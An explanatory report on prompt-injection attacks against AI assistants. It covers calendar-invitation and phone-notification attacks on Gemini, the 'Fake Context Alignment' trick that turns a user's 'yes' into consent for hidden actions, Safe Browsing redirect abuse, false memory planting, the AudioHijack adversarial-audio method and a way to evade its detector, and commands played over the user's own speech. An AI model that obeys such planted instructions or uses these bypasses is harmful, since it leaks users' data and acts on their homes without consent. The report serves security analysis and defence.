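|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

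A very likely attack with critical impact is a critical risk. All the other scenarios have the same likelihood score except phishing, which scores lower because the victim must also type something into a fake page. Differences in impact therefore produce nearly all the differences in these results:

| Scenarios | Risk | Estimated risk with the researchers' proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Live video, opening windows, stealing email details, worm | Critical | Medium |
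| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech, boiler, lights, location | High | Low |
| Spam, changing the calendar, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

### What the 73% figure means

Nassi and colleagues conclude that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. In their own list, ten of the 14 threats do, or 71%. The difference may arise because their main table has two entries for the Zoom attack, and counting both gives 11 of 15, or 73%. Leaving out the three scenarios they did not demonstrate barely changes the result, since eight of the remaining 11, or 73%, are rated high or above.

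The result would also hold if the scores were somewhat lower. The average of 2.5 is only just above the cut-off for "very likely", and lowering any one factor by a point would reduce it to 2.33, or "likely". The four critical risks would then become very high, but the same ten scenarios would still be high or above. The boiler, the lights, the abusive speech and the location attack would drop to medium only if the total across the six factors fell from 15 to ten, and six of the 14 scenarios would still be high.

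A bigger problem is that the likelihood score measures only how easy the attack is to attempt. None of its six factors covers how often Gemini follows the planted instruction or how many people are trying to plant one. An invitation that worked every time would get the same score as one that worked once in fifty attempts, so the label "very likely" is misleading.

The percentage also depends on how the researchers divided their list. The boiler and the lights count as two high risks, although they involve essentially the same attack on different appliances. The researchers also rate some impacts generously. Nassi and colleagues rate opening the windows as a severe safety risk because a burglar could climb in, but WIRED describes shutters rolling up. The scenario would still be critical for privacy, since someone outside could take photographs.

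The researchers scored their own attacks, and an independent group might have scored them differently. They tested only on their own accounts, which was the ethical choice but meant that they controlled the settings and knew when to say thanks. They were also open about hoping the paper would alert the industry to the danger, as the remote hacking of a Jeep in 2015 had alerted carmakers.

Still, the central finding doesn't depend on the scoring. Three people with ordinary equipment used plain English instructions to get a widely used commercial assistant to leak personal data and start a video call. Security expert Bruce Schneier called the work "really good research" in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, published on Schneier on Security. The 73% is best read as a ranking of what could go wrong if the attack works, and is a poor guide to a Gemini user's chance of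 becoming a victim. Wen told WIRED that malicious hackers had not exploited the flaws and that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare".

However, Zorz (2026) reports in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* that email security companies have seen a sharp rise in attacks delivered through calendar invitations. These attacks target people, not their assistants, but they show that attackers can get malicious invitations onto calendars in practice.

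### Google's fixes

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to prepare fixes and met the researchers online in March. In its formal reply, which the paper prints in full, the company thanked them and said it had accelerated work already under way. It also called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live products.

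The fixes work at different points in the attack. Content classifiers, separate models trained to recognise malicious instructions, check emails, files and other material and remove what they flag before Gemini uses it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* said in June 2025 that the company was still rolling out the classifiers. Google also places reminders around the content, telling the model to stick to the user's task.

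Google also limits what Gemini can do with an instruction that gets past the classifiers. It improved the detection of suspicious links, because the meeting, email and location attacks all depended on opening one. Gemini can replace such a link in its answer with a notice. Google also made Gemini ask for confirmation before more of the risky operations that involve personal data, other apps or devices in the home. Deleting a calendar event, for example, may now require the user's approval. Classifiers and confirmations both have limits, which affect many assistants besides Gemini.

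Google said that it re-ran the original attacks along with many variations and confirmed that the defences held, but gave no figures. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), from SafeBreach, the security firm where Yair works, partly supports this. It reports that a SafeBreach researcher tried delayed tool invocation again and Gemini refused every time, but that he then found a way around the new defences.

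In January 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported that the security company Miggo had found another invitation attack, which Google had since blocked. This time the instructions were in the event's description. Malwarebytes' *Malicious Google Calendar invites could expose private data* (2026) explains that when the user asked about the day's meetings, Gemini created a new event and wrote the details of the other meetings into it. Those details included participants, locations and notes, so this attack could expose more than the six titles in the 2025 demonstration. Because it exposed the data through the calendar itself, checking web links would do little to stop it. Google has since written that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

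### How much risk remains

Nassi and colleagues estimate that a set of five defences they propose would reduce every risk to medium or below. The defences Google installed overlap with this set, but the estimate is not a test of them.

The researchers propose five defenses. One is to keep each agent's context separate and let only the orchestrator start agents. They say Gemini already worked this way when they attacked it. Another is to ask the user for confirmation whenever one request triggers more than one tool. They also propose simple checks for abnormal inputs and outputs, and user approval for actions that draw on outside data. The most unusual proposal is to run each request twice, once with the outside data and once without it. If a request to list events would open a window only when the invitation is included, the assistant should stop and ask the user.

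They assume that beating all five would take an AI expert with a cluster of GPUs (the chips used to run and train AI models), detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The likelihood score then falls to

$$\frac{1+1+3+0+0+2}{6} \approx 1.17,$$

which is just under the 1.2 cut-off for "moderately likely". If just one factor were a point higher, the average would be 1.33, and all six of the medium risks, including live video and stolen emails, would go back up to high. Google's own fixes turned out to be cheaper to beat than this: the SafeBreach researcher who got around them did so by trial and error.

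## Gemini and the malicious phone notification

After the calendar research, Google stopped Gemini from following planted instructions triggered by a "thanks". One of the three researchers behind that work, Or Yair, then found another way in through ordinary text messages. His results, which SafeBreach published on 3 June 2026, concern Gemini's voice assistant on Android phones. When the phone's owner asked Gemini to read out new notifications, an attacker's message could make it invent a message from someone the owner knew. The attacker's message could also lead the owner to unknowingly approve an action, such as opening a window at home.

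### Anyone who can message the phone

The attack uses Utilities, the same Gemini agent that opened web addresses and apps in the calendar attacks. Utilities can also read and reply to notifications if the owner gives the Google app permission. The sample requests in Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* include "Do I have any new messages?" and "Play my WhatsApp messages." The Hacker News points out that Gemini doesn't have this feature on iPhones or on the web, so the attack worked only on Android.

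When the owner makes one of these requests, the agent adds the text of the notifications to Gemini's context, no matter who wrote them. Yair found that Gemini would follow instructions in that text if he wrote them in much the same format as the calendar ones. An attacker could send the instructions by SMS, WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram or Messenger, without installing any software on the phone.

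Yair calls the number of ways in "effectively infinite". That is only a mild exaggeration, although SafeBreach sells security products and benefits from alarming findings. Google Calendar has one setting that can keep out invitations from strangers, whereas each messaging app has its own rules about who can write to whom. The problem also extends beyond notifications to agents that operate a phone by reading its screen and tapping. *Not an A11y* (2026) argues that these agents should treat any text they come across as untrusted unless the user has authorised it.

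Locking the phone doesn't necessarily help. Gemini can read messages in notifications and control most smart devices while the phone is locked, according to Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked*. The owner has to turn on several settings before Gemini will read messages on a locked phone, and Gemini still asks the owner to unlock the phone before it reads the calendar.

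People holding their phone can swipe down to see their notifications, so Yair expects them to ask Gemini mainly when their hands are busy, such as while driving. He has no usage figures, but the guess is plausible. A driver can't safely check what Gemini says against the screen. Gemini also summarises long messages unless the owner asks for the full text, so people are used to hearing Gemini's wording instead of the sender's.

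### Messages that nobody sent

Yair's simplest attacks only changed what Gemini said. He could make it report an error and ask the user to tap a link to refresh, which is a common way to start a phishing attack. He could also make it announce a message that didn't exist. In one demonstration, Gemini told the user that a manager had sent a WhatsApp message asking them to upload research documents to a Google Drive folder. In a real attack, the folder would belong to the attacker.

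For that version, the attacker has to know the manager's name. Yair then removed this requirement by telling Gemini to attribute the fake message to the first real name it found in the owner's other notifications, which it has already loaded by the time it follows the planted instruction. He concludes that an attacker could send the same text to millions of people without researching any of them. However, he demonstrated the trick on his own test setup, and Google would have a better chance of spotting one text sent to millions of phones.

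A fake message notification is much more useful to an attacker than a calendar event. A strange event title stands out, but a request that seems to come from a colleague sounds normal when the owner's own assistant reads it out. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* advises people to be careful with content from strangers, which doesn't help if Gemini attributes the message to someone they know. The owner could still discover the fake before uploading anything by opening WhatsApp and finding no such message.

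### What Gemini accepted as a "yes"

To open a window or start a video call, Yair had to make Gemini use a tool, and Google's new defences made this harder. He first tried delayed tool invocation, the method from the calendar attacks. He told Gemini to open the window when the user next said "yes" or "thanks", but it refused every time.

Yair then tested which requests Gemini would accept. Gemini opened the window when the user asked it to, and also when the planted text made it ask "Do you want to open the window?" and the user said yes. From these results, he deduced that a security check compares the user's last words with Gemini's last output. A "yes" makes sense as permission to open the window if Gemini has just asked about it, but not if Gemini has only summarised some messages.

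Google has not confirmed that the check works this way. The Hacker News describes it as Yair's interpretation of tests from the outside, while Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* presents it as fact. Yair could have seen the same results if Google had trained Gemini itself to refuse actions that didn't fit the conversation, instead of adding a separate check. His next step would work in both cases. He needed a question that counted as part of the conversation but that the user wouldn't understand or hear.

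### Fake Context Alignment

Yair calls his solution Fake Context Alignment. The planted message makes Gemini produce a request for permission to carry out the attacker's action, along with a harmless question. When the user answers the harmless question, Gemini treats the answer as permission for the action.

In the first version, Gemini asked in Chinese whether the user wanted to open the window, then asked in English, "Is that all you needed me to do?" Yair expected someone who didn't know Chinese to take the Chinese question for a glitch and answer the English one.

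In the other version, Yair put the question about the window into a link displayed as ordinary words. Gemini showed the text of such links on the screen but skipped it when reading aloud, so the user heard only an apology for an error and "are you there?" Yair then combined the two methods by writing the hidden question in Chinese.

| Version | What the user hears | Question that authorises the action | When the user might notice |
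|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign language | A Chinese sentence, then a harmless English question | Spoken in Chinese | If they know Chinese or find the sentence suspicious |
| Unspoken link | Only the harmless English question | Shown on the screen in English | If they look at the screen |
| Combined | Only the harmless English question | Shown on the screen in Chinese | If they look at the screen and either read Chinese or distrust the link |

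Yair's attack gets past the confirmation step because a "yes" is evidence of consent only if the person knew what the question was. Checking the speaker's voice might have stopped the recorded "yes" in the Echo attacks, but it would not have stopped Yair's attack, because the owner said "yes" themselves.

A spoken conversation also makes that "yes" easier to get. When Gemini's voice assistant asks a question, it opens the microphone and waits for the answer. Instead of waiting for a "thanks", the attacker could write a question for Gemini to ask, such as "are you there?", which few people would answer with "no". If an attack needed more than one step, the attacker could have Gemini ask several questions in a row.

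SafeBreach did not test the attack on ordinary users, so it is unclear how many would carry on after hearing a sentence in Chinese. The household tests of the fake Alexa skill slightly support Yair's expectation, since participants blamed its slowness on a bug. But a sudden change of language is odder than a slow answer, and the unspoken link seems the more convincing method for someone who is driving.

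### Opening windows and starting a video call

The false consent let Yair use Gemini's tools again. In all the smart-home demonstrations SafeBreach describes, Gemini opens a window. The company also lists boilers and lights, which Gemini controls through the same Google Home agent, so attacks on them would probably have worked too.

To start a video call, Yair had to get past another new defence. Gemini now checked web addresses against Safe Browsing, Google's database of dangerous sites, and blocked any that were rated unsafe or not recognised. But he found that a domain automatically gets a "safe" rating after hosting a harmless website for a while. An attacker could wait for that rating and then redirect the site to a Zoom link. Gemini followed the redirect without asking the user, and the phone opened Zoom, joined the meeting and streamed video.

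He used SafeBreach's own domain for the demonstration but set the test phone to connect to a local server, so the real website never redirected anyone. The test therefore showed that Gemini relied on the domain's rating and followed the redirect, but not how long a live site could keep its rating after it began sending visitors into video calls.

SafeBreach says it restored "almost all" of the harmful scenarios from the calendar research. Its list includes finding the user's rough location from their IP address and downloading files to the phone, but not stealing meeting details or emails. The calendar attacks had sent out stolen text by adding it to web addresses as parameters. Yair found that Gemini now seemed to refuse addresses with added parameters, even on a domain rated safe, which may explain why those thefts aren't on the list. Kaspersky says attackers can get around this kind of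 protection "one way or another", but doesn't show how.

### False memories and a daily task

Yair also used Fake Context Alignment to make changes that would outlast the conversation: he saved information to Gemini's long-term memory and set up a recurring task. In his earlier experiments, delayed instructions had triggered Gemini's other tools but had never done either of these things. He suspected that Google guarded these features more strictly.

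In the memory attack, Gemini silently asked whether it should remember the user's name as "Danny". The user heard "Is that all you need?", said yes, and Gemini saved the name. A wrong name is harmless, but an attacker could plant something more useful, such as Kaspersky's example of an instruction to recommend a particular company whenever the user asks about investments. Nobody has demonstrated this example through a notification.

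Lasting effects were new to Yair's demonstrations, as SafeBreach says, but Johann Rehberger had already used a document to plant false memories in Gemini. Yair's contribution was to plant them through a phone notification and a spoken answer, after Google had strengthened its defences.

Rehberger noted in his post on Embrace The Red that Gemini displays a clear notice when it saves a memory, with a link to the full list of saved memories. Someone reading a summary on a screen has a fair chance of seeing that notice, but a driver would probably miss it and might not look at the list for months.

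Gemini stores these memories with the user's Google account. Yair reasons that a false memory planted through a phone would therefore also affect Gemini on the owner's tablet, computer or smart speaker. This follows from how the feature works, but none of the demonstrations SafeBreach describes shows a second device acting on a false memory.

In the last demonstration, the user's "yes" created a task that made Gemini read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm. The task doesn't send the messages to the attacker, but it would make Gemini load new notifications every evening without the user asking. An attacker who sent another message shortly before 8 pm might be able to give Gemini new instructions each day. Yair didn't demonstrate this second stage.

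### Google's fix

Yair reported the attacks to Google on 17 August 2025, the month the calendar research came out. SafeBreach says Google gave the problem high priority. On 14 November, 89 days after the report, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the attacks. It made the change on its own servers, so users didn't have to update anything. SafeBreach waited more than six months before publishing. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, SafeBreach wanted to raise awareness of the continuing risk and encourage better defences.

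SafeBreach mentions no change to the way Gemini reads links aloud or decides what a "yes" refers to. If neither has changed, an attacker who found wording that the classifier missed might be able to repeat the trick. SafeBreach recommends that developers track everything an assistant communicates to its user, including text the user may not perceive. For Gemini, that could mean accepting a spoken "yes" only in answer to a question it asked aloud in the user's language.

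In April 2026, Google said it continually catalogues new attacks, generates variations on them and uses these to retrain its classifiers and Gemini itself. In urgent cases, it can more quickly change fixed rules, such as which tools Gemini may use one after another or which links it may open. Google reported that training had made attacks succeed less often but gave no figures. SafeBreach claimed its attacks worked "reliably" but also gave no success rates.

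### Has anyone used it?

The Hacker News and Jungco's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* (2026) both reported that there is no evidence criminals have used the technique. Outsiders would struggle to find any, because the instructions arrive in private messages. When Google studied prompt injections on public web pages, it found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to influence search results. The malicious examples were generally crude, though they increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The study didn't cover private messages or most social media, so it provides little evidence about notifications.

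Some databases make the threat look more established than it is. *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classifies the research as an incident because someone had exploited the flaw "in demonstrations". Those demonstrations were Yair's tests on his own equipment, so counting such entries as real harm would inflate the estimate.

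Users who don't want to depend on the classifier can disconnect Utilities in Gemini's settings or turn off the Google app's access to notifications in Android. Kaspersky, which sells security software, suggests hiding message previews so that notifications show that a message has arrived but not its text. Each of these measures also prevents Gemini from reading genuine messages aloud to a driver.

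## Instructions hidden inside audio recordings

An altered audio recording may sound normal to the user, and it contains no text they could find and read, as the owner of a phone or calendar could in principle have done in the Gemini attacks. In AudioHijack, an attack that Chen and colleagues developed in 2026, the attacker makes small changes to a song, voice message or meeting recording. When a user later asks an assistant to transcribe or describe the recording, the model does something the attacker chose, such as emailing out the user's calendar.

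The user normally supplies the recording without knowing that anyone has altered it. Some agents that people run themselves, such as OpenClaw, can also fetch audio from web pages and messages automatically, so the user might never choose the file.

### The 2023 proof of concept

The idea goes back to Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. They altered sounds and images to manipulate PandaGPT, an open model that accepts both, and altered images to manipulate a similar model called LLaVA. In one example, a user asked PandaGPT to describe a sound and got a phishing message. In another, an altered sound made PandaGPT's first reply include an instruction to mention Italy. That reply stayed in the context and influenced the model's later answers.

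Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker could influence even a chatbot with no internet access, because the user gives it the altered file. They didn't try to make the attack stealthy. They set no limit on how much they changed the sound, and the user could see the planted instruction in the first reply. They also gave no success rates.

They had first tried adding the instruction openly, as text in an image or speech in a recording, but it didn't work in their experiments. Newer models sometimes obey spoken commands in a recording. Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, inserted synthetic speech into recordings and asked Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model, questions about them. The smaller version followed the inserted command at least partly in 18% of cases, and the larger in 12%. *Render Before Reading* (2026) compared typed and spoken versions of the same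 planted instructions. On GPT-Audio mini, the attack success rate was 27.3% for typed instructions and 1.3% for spoken ones. On Qwen3.5 Omni plus, the rates were 50.5% and 15.8%. A spoken command is also obvious to anyone who plays the recording, so an attacker has good reason to look for another method.

### How a model combines sound and text

Three of the 13 audio-language models that Chen and colleagues attacked turn sound into tokens. They cut the sound into short slices and replace each slice with the closest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. The language model then treats the entries much like extra words in its vocabulary.

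In nine of the other models, an encoder (a network that analyses sound) produces a series of numerical features, and an adapter converts them into the form the model uses for text. This keeps more acoustic detail than a codebook does. The last model, Kimi-Audio, combines both methods.

In all three designs, the recording and the user's request are both in the model's context, with no intermediate transcript that a developer could filter. The developer could run a separate speech recogniser on the recording, but AudioHijack doesn't add spoken words to the sound. The recogniser would probably return the original speech, or very little if the recording was music, and the filter would find nothing wrong with that transcript. Chen and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

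### How the attacker alters the recording

The attacker first chooses the text the model should produce. In the calendar attack, this text is the start of a reply agreeing to list the user's events and email them to an outside address. A model predicts each part of a reply partly from what it has already written, so once it has written this agreement, it is likely to continue by calling the tools, even though nobody made the request.

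The attacker then runs a recording through their own copy of the model and calculates which tiny changes to the sound would make the chosen reply more probable. They make those changes and repeat the process a few thousand times. Codebooks make this calculation difficult because a tiny change to the sound usually leaves the closest entry the same, so it has no measurable effect. Chen and colleagues got around this by calculating the changes as if the model used a weighted mix of entries, which does respond to small changes.

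They guide the process with a score made up of three penalties, which the computer tries to make as small as possible:

$$L = L_{\text{response}} + \alpha L_{\text{echo}} + \beta L_{\text{attention}}$$

$L_{\text{response}}$ is high when the model is unlikely to give the chosen reply. $L_{\text{echo}}$ measures how far the altered recording is from a copy of the original with ordinary room echo added. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the second and third penalties.

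The echo is meant to disguise the changes. Adding a disturbance directly to a recording tends to produce electronic noise, so Chen and colleagues instead passed each fifth of a second of audio through a short filter. They started with the measured echo of a real room and adjusted the filter during training. The result should sound as though it was recorded in a different room.

The third penalty concerns attention, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier part of the context influences the next piece of the reply. If $W$ is the average share of attention that the recording gets while the model writes the chosen reply, then

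$$L_{\text{attention}} = \max(\kappa - W,\ 0).$$

Chen and colleagues set $\kappa$, the minimum share of the attention, at 0.015, or 1.5%. A recording that gets 1% incurs a penalty of 0.005, and one that gets 1.5% or more incurs none.

#### Working on requests the attacker has never seen

The attacker doesn't know whether the user will ask for a transcript, a summary or the name of a song. If they train the recording on one request, the changes may work only with that wording. Chen and colleagues therefore averaged $L_{\text{response}}$ over 100 sample requests, some typed and some spoken, to favour changes that worked with all of them. They then tested the recording on 100 other requests.

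The researchers tested how much this mattered on Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral. Recordings trained on a single pair of requests, one typed and one spoken, produced the intended behaviour in only 18–65% of trials with new requests. Training on many requests raised this to more than 77% for every kind of misbehaviour. In the failed attacks, the model's attention had shifted from the recording to the user's request, which is why the researchers added the attention penalty. The penalty raised the success rate by 11 to 33 percentage points for recordings trained on one pair, but by only 1 to 14 points for those trained on many requests, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the variety of requests.

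An attacker doesn't need a large collection of them either. With only 20 sample requests, the success rate stayed above 64%.

### What the altered recordings made models do

Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of misbehaviour. The recordings could make a model claim it couldn't hear any audio, refuse an ordinary request, say something false, pass on a phishing link, adopt a new persona such as a pirate, or use a tool without permission.

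For everything except tool use, the researchers chose ten replies and tested each on all 13 models with 100 unseen requests, giving 13,000 trials. Three other language models judged whether the misbehaviour had occurred. The average success rate across the models ranged from 84% to 94%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. Only three of the models could use tools, and the averages in the tool-use tests ranged from 79% to 96%. Both ends of the paper's headline range of 79–96% therefore come from the tests on those three models.

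SpeechGPT resisted much better than the other models, misbehaving in only 15–42% of trials. The researchers attribute this to its codebook of just 1,000 entries. The other two models that rely on tokens have more than 16,300 entries each, which gives an attacker finer control. A small codebook is an unattractive defence, though, because it also discards more of the sound. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes stated the planted falsehood and then corrected it.

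Most of the test recordings lasted 15 seconds. In longer ones, the rest of the audio can weaken the effect of the altered part. When the researchers altered 15 seconds of a one-minute clip, Gemma-3n responded that it could hear nothing in 97% of trials. In a ten-minute clip, this fell to 58%, but altering 30 seconds raised it to 89%. An attacker would therefore need to alter only a short part of a recorded meeting.

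Futurism's *The Quiet Place* quotes Chen as saying it takes "just half an hour" to train the signal. That fits the paper's figure of 32 minutes for the one-minute clip, using two professional GPUs. The ten-minute clip took 107 minutes.

#### Sending the calendar by email

In the tool tests, the models could search the web, download a file, list calendar events and send email. The calendar attack was the hardest because it took two tool calls in a row. The attacker couldn't write the second call in advance, since the email had to contain the events the first call returned.

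Ultravox completed the whole sequence in 95% of trials, Phi-4-Multimodal in 83% and Voxtral-Mini in 59%. Chen and colleagues calculated these rates by multiplying three proportions: how often the model called the tools, how often it wrote the calls correctly, and how often correctly written calls ran with the right details. For Voxtral-Mini, this gives

$$0.63 \times 0.97 \times 0.96 \approx 0.59.$$

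Nearly all the failures came from the first step, because Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email. It asked inconsistently, so this was apparently a behavior learned in training. To make confirmation dependable, the software around the model would have to require it.

The researchers defined the tools themselves and used no personal data, so no real person's calendar leaked. The test still shows how a user who had linked a calendar and an email account could expose several days of appointments by asking what was in an altered recording. Google improved its checks on suspicious links after the calendar-invitation attacks, but they wouldn't stop this attack, because the email tool can send the data without a link.

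### Microsoft's and Mistral's commercial services

Chen and colleagues then sent recordings to three models through the commercial interfaces of Microsoft Azure and Mistral. They had prepared these recordings on their own copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini. For each kind of misbehaviour, they picked 50 trials that had succeeded on those copies.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral-Mini | Mistral Voxtral-Small |
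|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing a request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Stating a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passing on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopting a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The tool results are lower than those from the local tests, even though the selection makes them look better. An attacker can also discard recordings that fail on their own copy, so it was reasonable to start with ones that worked. But each trial also includes the user's request, which a real attacker can't choose. With only 50 trials each, the tool rates also have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

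The recordings led working commercial services to make sensitive web searches, download files from an address the attacker controlled and send user information by email, even though the researchers didn't know exactly how the services presented tools to the model.

In the Voxtral-Small column, the attacker has a related model rather than a copy of the target. Voxtral-Small uses the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different, much larger language model. Attacks meant to cause simple misbehaviour still worked in more than half the trials. Attacks meant to produce a phishing link worked in only 14%, probably because a link is useless unless the model reproduces every character.

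The researchers told both companies about their findings before publishing. According to CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*, Microsoft said the work improved understanding of how resilient its models are, and that developers can add their own safeguards in their applications. Mistral did not respond before publication. Microsoft's response leaves much of the work of preventing these attacks to the companies that build products on its models.

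### Would a listener notice?

AudioHijack changes sound that people can hear, and is designed to make the change seem natural. The word "inaudible" in CyberInsider's headline fits the ultrasonic attacks better.

By acoustic measures, the method hides its changes well. In speech recordings, the remaining disturbance had roughly 1/800 of the power of the recording. The altered speech scored 3.16 on a standard measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, while the better of two methods that add a disturbance directly scored 2.23. The changes were best hidden in music, because it often has echo already.

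However, Chen and colleagues compared each altered recording with a version of the original that already had echo. Their figures therefore show that the altered recordings sound much like echoey ones, but are weaker evidence of how the altered recordings compare with the originals. Someone who knew the song well might notice the echo. The researchers published samples but didn't test whether listeners could pick out the altered ones. Someone who receives an unfamiliar voice message has no original to compare it with, and many real recordings sound worse.

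The model's reply could also reveal the attack, because it contains the text the attacker chose. A user might notice the assistant unexpectedly agreeing to send an email, but by then the assistant may have sent it.

### Detecting an altered recording

Warning the model didn't help much. Chen and colleagues gave Voxtral-Mini a description of the attack, with an example of a normal reply and a hijacked one. This reduced the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour, and by more for refusals and phishing links.

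They also had the model compare its own reply with the user's request. This caught only 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies. It missed almost all the attacks that made the model refuse to help or say it couldn't hear, because such replies look ordinary. It was better at catching openly malicious replies.

Checks on the sound itself were no more reliable. One method hid part of the recording and measured how much the model's predictions changed, on the theory that adversarial changes are fragile. Even at its best setting, it misclassified about a fifth of the altered recordings and about a fifth of the normal ones. Another method, WaveGuard, filters or resamples a recording and checks whether the model's output changes. It was designed for speech recognisers, and here it did little better than guessing.

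The most successful detector used the model's attention. An altered recording has to draw attention away from the user's request, so Chen and colleagues measured the difference between attention to the recording and attention to the request throughout the model, then trained a simple classifier on the pattern. The classifier caught 93% of the altered recordings (its recall), and 98% of the recordings it flagged were altered (its precision).

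An attacker who knows about the detector can make it less effective. When the researchers lowered the minimum share of attention in their training from 0.015 to 0.01, the detector missed almost a third of the altered recordings. Its recall fell to 69% and its precision to 90%, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than ten percentage points. The researchers changed only this one setting, and an attacker who trained recordings directly against the detector might do better.

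False alarms could be a problem too. If half the recordings in the first test were altered, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the normal ones. If one recording in a thousand were malicious in real use, the detector would raise about 20 false alarms for each attack it caught. An assistant could respond to an alarm by answering the question without using its tools. Running such a detector requires access to the model's internal activity, which many developers who use a model through a commercial interface don't have.

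#### Training the model to ignore the command

Hong and colleagues tried to remove the weakness from the model itself. They inserted a spoken command into each recording and made a second copy with silence in its place. They then trained the model to respond to the recording with the command as the original model had responded to the copy without it. On their benchmark, the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni then followed none of the inserted commands. It answered 60% of users' questions correctly, compared with 26% under attack without the defence and 61% on clean recordings. An earlier defence, ARGUS, blocked nearly all the commands but left accuracy at 33%.

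The commands in this test were spoken audibly in a single stretch of the recording, and Hong and colleagues didn't adapt them to the defence. AudioHijack spreads its changes through the sound and has no spoken command to replace with silence. The same kind of training might work with pairs of altered and unaltered recordings, but the published result doesn't show this.

### How much the attacker has to know

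AudioHijack requires access to the internals of the target model or a close relative, which Microsoft and Mistral had both published. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings don't transfer well between models, especially across families. The researchers attacked local models with two to nine billion parameters and a commercial one with 24 billion, so the results are weak evidence about the largest closed models.

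In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) describe an attack that needs less information. They trained it using only the audio encoder of Qwen2-Audio, which comes from OpenAI's openly available Whisper speech recogniser. They looked for one faint disturbance that would make the encoder's output for any recording resemble its output for a chosen spoken phrase. Companies often combine an open encoder with a private language model, so this kind of attack could affect their products.

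Ziv and colleagues made one disturbance for each of three phrases: a wake phrase, "Unlock the door" and "I will delete your data". On recordings the training hadn't included, average success ranged from 72.8% to 92.6%. They counted a success when Qwen2-Audio's transcription matched the phrase exactly, and they didn't connect the model to a door lock. They also tested only one complete model. The model interprets the altered recording as a spoken command, so this attack, unlike AudioHijack, might be caught by a filter on the model's own transcript.

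Audio changes that only confuse one system seem more likely to work on others than changes that control it. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), recordings altered using the small version of Whisper caused the large version to get about half the words wrong, and they also disrupted recognisers with different designs. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) gives an example where Whisper turned a sentence about a woman wanting to go home from a park into garbled text about the Olympics. An attacker could use this to spoil a transcript, but would need to get a specific response from the assistant to steal someone's calendar data.

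#### Other evidence

Chen and colleagues released their code and data, so other researchers can repeat the experiment. Related studies support parts of it using different methods. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, also used subtle changes to sound to make Qwen2-Audio respond to a wake phrase or a request to change a calendar event, and they extended their attacks to real-world conditions. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) describes altered recordings designed to make three open models keep generating output until they reach their length limit. These results make it unlikely that AudioHijack depends on something peculiar to one laboratory's set-up, though all of the studies used Qwen2-Audio, a model from 2024.

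Press coverage went beyond what the experiments showed. OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, says the attacks can hijack smart speakers. Feedbagel's *Researchers Demonstrate How Inaudible Audio Commands in Podcasts and Videos Can Hijack* quotes an article saying that criminals "can now access your private photos, bank accounts" and other connected information. Chen and colleagues tested no phones, smart speakers, photo libraries or bank accounts. They sent audio files directly to models, so they didn't show that a podcast played aloud in a room and picked up by a microphone would have the same effect.

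## Commands played over the user's own speech

AudioHijack reached its target models as sound files. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead studies an attacker who stands nearby and plays a command aloud while the user is talking to an assistant. The assistant is already listening, so the attacker doesn't need the wake word. The attacker also doesn't need access to the model's internals, which AudioHijack requires. In one test, a user asked the assistant to turn up the air conditioning, and it switched off the burglar alarm.

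### Two obstacles for the attacker

The microphone picks up both voices as a single signal, and the user is usually closer and louder. Liu and colleagues write the mixture as

$$y(t) = x_b(t) + \lambda \cdot \text{Boost}(x_{adv}(t)),$$

where $x_b$ is the user's speech, $x_{adv}$ is the disguised command and $\lambda$ sets its volume. The boost raises the command's power and evens out its loud and quiet parts, so that fewer syllables disappear under the user's voice. The attacker also shortens the command to fit the time in which the user is talking. A louder command is easier for people to notice, so the researchers added the most power to commands that listeners would struggle to understand anyway.

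Even if the command survives the mixing, the model may treat it as background noise and carry on with the user's request. The researchers therefore began each command with a short phrase that resembled a system notice or a change of task, much as the calendar attacks imitated Gemini's markers. The attack success rate ranged from 20% to 61% across the six phrases they tried.

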